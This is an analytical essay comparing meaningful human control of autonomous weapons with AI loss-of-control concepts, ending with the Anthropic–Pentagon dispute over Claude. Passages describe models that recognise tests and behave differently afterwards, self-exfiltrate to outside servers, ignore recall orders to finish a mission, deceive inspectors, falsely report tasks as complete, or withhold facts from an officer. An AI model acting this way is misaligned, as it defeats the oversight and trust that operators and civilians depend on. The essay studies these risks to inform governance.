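Meaningful human control is a duty, and people can breach it without causing any harm. A commander who launches a weapon she does not understand has breached it even if the weapon hits a tank and nothing else. Loss of control is an event to prevent, and a careless developer may avoid it by luck. The European Commission's code narrows this difference, because companies that sign it commit to assessing and reducing the risk. However, they do not have to show that a person was in control of each thing the model did.

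The two concepts also apply on different scales. Roff and Moyes ask whether someone knew enough about one attack, in one place and for a limited time. People who worry about loss of control consider everything a model does, in every copy, for as long as it runs. A model might complete a thousand tasks without error even though its developers can no longer correct it.

Diplomats and lawyers who discuss autonomous weapons generally assume that the machine has no aims of its own. It may malfunction or meet a situation its designers did not foresee, but it will not try to stop anyone from switching it off. This makes testing fairly informative, because a sensor that mistakes buses for armoured vehicles on the test range will probably do so in the field. Active loss of control undermines that assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly identify evaluation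 prompts as tests, and a model that can do this may behave differently once the test is over. An armed force that built such a model into a weapon could rely less on the realistic testing that the American directive requires.

Accountability and dignity matter even when a weapon kills one person, and the dignity objection would apply even to a machine more accurate than any soldier. Most writers on loss of control are instead concerned with catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues attribute to Gomez a different view, that losing control over an AI is a harm in itself, whatever the consequences. This is closer to the dignity argument, which is about the people a weapon kills, but Gomez has in mind a psychological harm to the people who lose control.

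Finally, different laws apply. Humanitarian law governs the use of weapons, while the EU's AI Act binds the companies that provide advanced models. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a frontier model were built into a weapon, the regulators who expect companies to look for deception in their models would therefore have no authority over the weapon, and the officials who review the weapon might have no practice in looking for deception.

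### Four cases

In the ICRC's example, a weapon strikes a bus that has gone back to carrying passengers. The weapon has worked as designed. Its users have not lost control of an AI system in the international report's sense, because no system has escaped their control and needs to be brought back under it. However, they lacked meaningful human control if they could not anticipate the bus's change of use or limit the weapon's operation to a period when that change was unlikely.

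Safety engineers might still call this a loss of control. Barrett and colleagues use an engineering method that treats any departure from a system's safety limits as a loss of control, and they stress that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. On this view, the users lost control of the attack even though they still controlled the machine. This is close to the ICRC's position that humans must control a weapon's effects.

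Suppose a model copies itself to outside servers and acquires computing power without using force against anyone. Meaningful human control does not apply, since there is no attack to control. The EU definition does apply, because the developers can no longer direct the model or shut it down. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a loss of control if the copies spread faster than anyone can find them, but not if a cloud company can quickly delete them. Bollinger and colleagues thought in June 2026 that existing systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities such an escape requires, though they saw the gap closing rapidly.

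Both concepts apply to a model that directs armed drones and ignores a recall order. The operators cannot deactivate the drones in time, so the drones fail one of the measures in the expert group's December 2025 draft unless they neutralise themselves. The operators have also lost the ability to direct and shut down the model, as in the EU definition. The international report's definition is harder to apply because it concerns the cost of regaining control. If the drones run out of power after forty minutes, people regain control by waiting, but many may die in the meantime, and it is unclear whether those deaths are part of the cost.

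The remedy depends on why the system failed to return. A software fault that discards the order is an ordinary malfunction, which engineers can repair. If the model processes the order but continues because returning would prevent it from completing its mission, it has actively undermined control and may also resist or evade correction. The commander may be unable to tell which has happened, but her duties to civilians are the same in both cases. If the system is purely military, the EU's rules will not apply to it, even though its failure fits the definition of loss of control in the EU's own code.

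A supervised missile defence system poses little problem under either concept while its crew are attentive. If they leave it running and stop watching, their meaningful human control weakens, but nobody has lost control in the active sense, because the off switch still works. This is closer to the habit Bollinger and colleagues describe, in which operators gradually transfer authority without intending to. One inattentive crew probably does not amount to passive loss of control, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that term for the effects of broad adoption.

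### A weapon with no recall link

Once a commander launches a weapon that has no recall link, nobody can direct, modify or stop it, which is close to the wording of the EU definition of loss of control. The same is true of an artillery shell, but nobody thinks a gunner loses control of a shell in flight. She exercised control when she aimed and fired, and the shell lands within seconds, roughly where she expected.

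More accurately, the commander gave up control. She did so by choice at a definite moment, and a court can ask whether she knew enough at that moment. Her judgement at launch probably covers a ten-minute search of open sea, but it does not cover a week's search of a province, where she has given up control she needed to keep. The expert group's December draft allowed for the more limited kind of launch, since it accepted a weapon that destroys or neutralises itself as an alternative to one that a person can deactivate.

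Of the two kinds of loss, passive loss is closer to this, because people hand over decisions and no machine resists them. But passive loss usually happens without anyone deciding on it. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", since it may be difficult to identify when it occurred. An army could lose control this way through a series of launches that each seemed reasonable. It might first let weapons operate without a radio link for ten minutes because the enemy jams signals, then for several hours, and later let software choose the search areas because the staff don't have time. Although each commander could answer for her own launch, perhaps nobody could answer for the overall change in how the army fought.

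The score that Huang and colleagues devised would not detect passive loss of control. Operators can stop checking a model that has no misaligned motive, and if the motive factor is zero, so is the whole score. Uuk and colleagues also leave passive loss out of their assessment, so neither study tries to measure the form of loss of control that has most in common with the weapons debate.

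## Arguments for and against a single account of control

A single account of control might cover both debates, even though the two concepts often lead to different conclusions about the same case. Three proposals would bring the debates closer together, but only the last offers a general definition of control.

An imaginary weapon that is perfectly aligned and never breaks the law is a useful test for all of them. Suppose a commander sends it into a province for a week to stop an enemy advance. It follows her wishes, including her wish to avoid certain kinds of harm, as well as if she had explained each one. It attacks only lawful targets, never causes disproportionate harm to civilians, and returns if she recalls it. Nobody has lost control of it in the active sense. However, the commander may not learn whom it killed, or why, until the week is over.

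Alignment and lawfulness could conflict. If the commander ordered a massacre, a weapon that obeyed would break the law. If it refused, she could not reliably direct it, which is close to the European Commission's definition of loss of control. People are glad when soldiers refuse such orders, but many AI safety researchers fear a machine that can overrule its commander. The test therefore assumes that her orders are lawful. This weapon does not appear in any of the proposals, so the verdicts on it are inferences from their arguments.

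### Weapons as a rehearsal for advanced AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, argues that governing autonomous weapons is practice for governing advanced AI. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The two problems are alike. In both, rivals race each other, armed forces take an interest, and people may be unable to predict a system or intervene in time.
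2. Advanced AI will require agreements among rival military powers, which cannot build the necessary institutions at short notice. Civilian bodies that work on AI, such as the OECD, tend to leave military matters out.
3. Autonomous weapons are the easiest place to start, because the public dislikes them, most AI researchers oppose an arms race in them, and few interest groups depend on them.
4. Governments should therefore agree on limits now, partly for the experience.

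This argument requires only that the two problems be similar enough for lessons from one to apply to the other, not that control mean the same thing in both debates.

Critics object that the world needs to learn how to develop advanced AI safely, and that armies barred from building autonomous weapons get no practice in making them safe. They also doubt that anyone has learned much about AI from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Defenders of the argument reply that hardly anyone wants to ban every autonomous system, so engineers could still learn from defensive and non-lethal ones. They expect a ban to provide experience in agreeing with rivals on which decisions to give to machines, and they think the Biological Weapons Convention is a better precedent than the mine ban. This is a good answer on diplomacy, but people would still learn little about technical safety from a treaty.

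*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Harvard and the US Army War College, proposes a voluntary consortium of states to set shared tests for AI-powered weapons, such as how far their performance drops in unfamiliar surroundings. Each government would run the tests itself and keep its secrets. This might teach us more about controlling advanced AI, although the researchers do not call it a rehearsal for that. They treat meaningful human control, the fear of existential risk from future AI, and the American standard of appropriate human judgement as separate narratives, and find all three too loosely defined to put into practice.

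The Review Conference of November 2026 is harder for the institute to explain. Max Tegmark, speaking for the institute, blamed the consensus rule for "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years", in a statement quoted by Løvold. Perhaps no state should have a veto over rules on AI. But the institute had called these weapons the easiest case, and if governments cannot agree on them after more than a decade, the prospects for agreement on advanced AI look worse. Negotiating in a different forum may not help enough. States negotiated the mine ban outside the weapons convention, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it. An agreement on advanced AI would achieve little without the United States and China.

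If a weapon were perfectly aligned, the two problems would have much less in common. States might still race to build it, but its users could rely on it and recall it. The institute would presumably still object, because it also considers letting machines decide to kill gravely wrong. Settling whether machines may make that decision would not prepare anyone for advanced AI in general, because most AI systems do not kill people.

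### Tracking and tracing for AI agents

When nobody can supervise a weapon during an attack, control has to come from judgement beforehand. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply a similar idea to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. They start from the tracking and tracing conditions and argue in four steps:

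1. An agent may take dozens of small actions an hour. A person who approves each one loses the benefit of having an agent, and a person who only reviews the overall results may find a problem too late.
2. Some harms appear only in the pattern. An agent that manages a professor's correspondence may have a good reason for declining each meeting, and yet over a week it may mostly turn away her students.
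3. That pattern goes against a "distal" reason, her commitment to teaching them, which is remote from any single decision. An agent under meaningful control has to respond to such reasons as well as to immediate ones.
4. She must therefore state them in advance, in a form that the agent can follow and that she can later compare with its record.

Baum and colleagues call this statement a normative agenda. It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on its actions, and the considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case. It also lists escalation triggers, conditions such as high uncertainty or high stakes under which the agent must hand a decision back. After each period of work, the professor inspects the record and revises the agenda.

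A commander could write an agenda for a weapon that, for example, names the aim and the area and requires the weapon to ask before striking near a village. This would resemble the expert group's limits on area and duration, but it would also give the weapon reasons to weigh. Revising the agenda after a failure is a much worse method in war, though, because the failure may have killed people. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out draft agendas in simulations, which would help if the simulations were realistic. They also limit their account to one person overseeing agents. They say it needs further work before it can cover shared oversight or an institution, and oversight in an army involves both.

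Baum and colleagues' account of responsibility is still useful for weapons. They hold that a person who sets an agenda is answerable for harm of the kind her role required her to guard against, even if she could not have foreseen it and did nothing wrong. She had an opportunity to take precautions, so she owes an explanation, although a good one may clear her of blame. The company that supplied the agent may also be fully answerable. After an error that nobody foresaw, victims would therefore have someone to question, even if nobody could be convicted. The account would not give them a conviction or compensation, and Baum and colleagues leave the question of liability open.

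An agenda may give only an illusion of control, and Baum and colleagues concede that documents and inspections can be done just for show. They reply that their requirements let an inspector identify the illusion by asking whether the agenda contains real reasons and whether anyone has compared the agent's behaviour with them.

That reply deals better with a lazy overseer than with a deceptive agent. If a model behaves well because it expects an inspection, its record will match the agenda, and the inspector may be relying on justifications that the model wrote. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported tasks as complete when they were not. They would therefore add external safeguards, such as restricted access and automatic monitors, and they hold that nobody should deploy an agent for high-risk work if people cannot oversee it effectively. This position is consistent, but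 their account then depends on a solution to active loss of control that it does not supply.

The perfectly aligned weapon has no hidden dispositions, so deception is not a worry. But Baum and colleagues take another problem from Veluwenkamp. If a system responds to moral reasons that apply to everyone, its behaviour does not show whose reasons it is tracking. When the weapon spares a village for a reason anybody would have, nothing connects this to the commander in particular. Baum and colleagues answer that such reasons enter an agenda through a person's role, and a commander does have special duties of precaution. But this assumes that she contributes something. If the weapon would behave just as well without an agenda, she has nothing to contribute, and it is hard to see what control she exercises.

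Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, avoid this result with a stricter requirement. They also extend meaningful human control to AI in general, but in uses they consider high-risk, including autonomous weapons, they want AI only to support a person who makes the final decision. They would presumably reject the perfect weapon no matter how well it behaved.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

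*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin and colleagues, makes the most general proposal. They observe that people want control mainly for its results. For example, a farmer with an excellent harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook. Engineering definitions of control suit a power plant, but they do not explain how a teacher or a government can be in control. Chin and colleagues therefore define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would be met anyway.

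On this definition, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. An army may lose control of a drone and still control the battle. Control requires the ability to set and change goals; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and enough agreement among the goals of the different parts. People lose control when any of these fails, whether or not an AI system gains it. For example, a court that cannot cope with a flood of AI-generated evidence has lost some control.

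The definition easily covers failures in both debates. A commander whose weapon hits a bus has failed to achieve her goal, and so has a developer whose model evades shutdown. But the definition also counts a commander as in control if she sets a goal, such as stopping an advance, and a perfectly aligned weapon reliably achieves it, even though she exercised no judgement over whom the weapon killed. Chin and colleagues do not require people to control AI systems at all, so long as people keep control of what they care about. Advocates of meaningful human control would say that the commander had a duty to exercise judgement over whom the weapon killed.

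One reply is that the commander controls the operation but not the choice of targets, and that meaningful human control concerns the choice of targets. Another is that she may also want a person to decide who dies, and the weapon would defeat that goal. Both replies describe the situation correctly, but neither follows from the definition, which does not determine which level matters or which goals a commander ought to have. The requirement of meaningful human control applies even to a commander who does not care who decides, and who has therefore lost nothing by her own standards.

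The goal could instead be society's, since society may want people to make these decisions regardless of what a particular commander thinks. Someone would then have to establish what society wants, and governments in Geneva disagree about that. The definition therefore gives both debates a common vocabulary but does not set a standard for either.

### What the perfect weapon leaves unmet

Roff and Moyes require the commander to judge each attack. If she gave one order for the week, she has not done so, even though the weapon never errs. She may know that the weapon is reliable without understanding how it selects targets, in which case it is doubtful whether the tracing condition is met. If the weapon targets soldiers, the dignity objection also still applies.

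Some people would call these demands unnecessary. On their view, people want human judgement because machines make mistakes, and accountability because somebody must answer for unlawful deaths. This weapon makes no mistakes and causes no unlawful deaths. A commander who insisted on approving its attacks would sometimes make the wrong decision, and civilians would die so that she could be involved. Much of the ICRC's case against targeting people would also no longer apply, since it depends on the risk to civilians and to soldiers who are surrendering.

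This is a powerful argument, but it assumes that the law settles what to do. The law may permit an attack on sleeping conscripts the night before a ceasefire, but it doesn't require one. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage can also have more than one lawful answer. An aligned weapon can follow the commander's choice if she has made one, but if she has never considered the matter, the weapon has to make the decision, and no person has decided that those conscripts should die.

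The dignity objection is that a machine should not decide to kill, even if it makes no mistakes. Sceptics can reply that an artillery gunner who fires at a map reference may know nothing about the people there. But the gunner has still decided to fire on that place at that time. The objection is therefore more convincing as an argument against letting a weapon attack people unsupervised for a week than as an argument for constant supervision.

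There is also the practical reply that no commander could know she had this weapon. A flawed weapon might come with the same test results and manufacturer's assurances, so human judgement is a sensible safeguard. However, anyone who relies only on this reply must accept that the safeguard becomes less important as the evidence of alignment improves.

### Frontier models in military systems

As of April 2026, the US defence department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The department was already using such models for other work. The same paper mentions reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

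A model that only gives advice can raise both concerns about control. Suppose it ranks possible targets and an officer approves each strike. The system is not an autonomous weapon, because it cannot attack without her. But much of what she knows about the targets comes from the model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that people often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure. Worse, a misaligned model could leave out the facts that would have made her refuse. She might take her time, follow every procedure and still lack meaningful control over the attack, because people had lost control of the model that informed her.

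Controlling the model would not be enough either, because engineers might be able to correct it or shut it down at any moment while the officer approved its list without reading it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply special oversight to AI that only advises on lethal force, and would ban AI that directs human soldiers.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused on 26 February.

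Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal that day in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, that without proper oversight these weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. But he accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence, and said he had offered to help make the systems more reliable.

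This argument is about predictability and oversight. Meaningful human control requires both, and both also matter for directing a model reliably. In the statement, Amodei did not argue that Claude might resist correction or that machines should never decide to kill. Most of his objection, perhaps all of it, would not apply to the perfectly aligned weapon.

In the terms that Chin and colleagues use, the Pentagon's argument was about who is in control. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not "let any company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as Salcedo (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*. After a court ruling in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced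 AI tools' in Iran conflict*. AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in court, objected to a supplier's "private veto" over lawful operations. However, a government with complete authority over a weapon could still let it kill without any person's judgement.

The Pentagon had a reasonable point about democratic accountability, since voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. Amodei replied on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that private companies should have no part in operational decisions, and that his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". A supplier can refuse to sell for a particular purpose without supervising any operation, but once an army depends on the supplier's model, that refusal limits the operations the army can carry out.

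Parnell's assurance about autonomous weapons did not clearly rule out what Anthropic wanted to exclude, so the two sides were further apart than they sounded. Newsday reports his statement that the military did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The Congressional Research Service explains that the Pentagon's directive allows a person to assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Such a weapon involves a human in the directive's sense, but it is fully autonomous in Amodei's sense if it selects and engages its own targets.

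Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the company sued in two courts. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department's designation of Anthropic* reports that a district judge ruled for Anthropic, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the department's action under a different law by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. The ruling concerns the secretary's power to exclude a supplier, not how much a commander must know before using a weapon guided by a frontier model.
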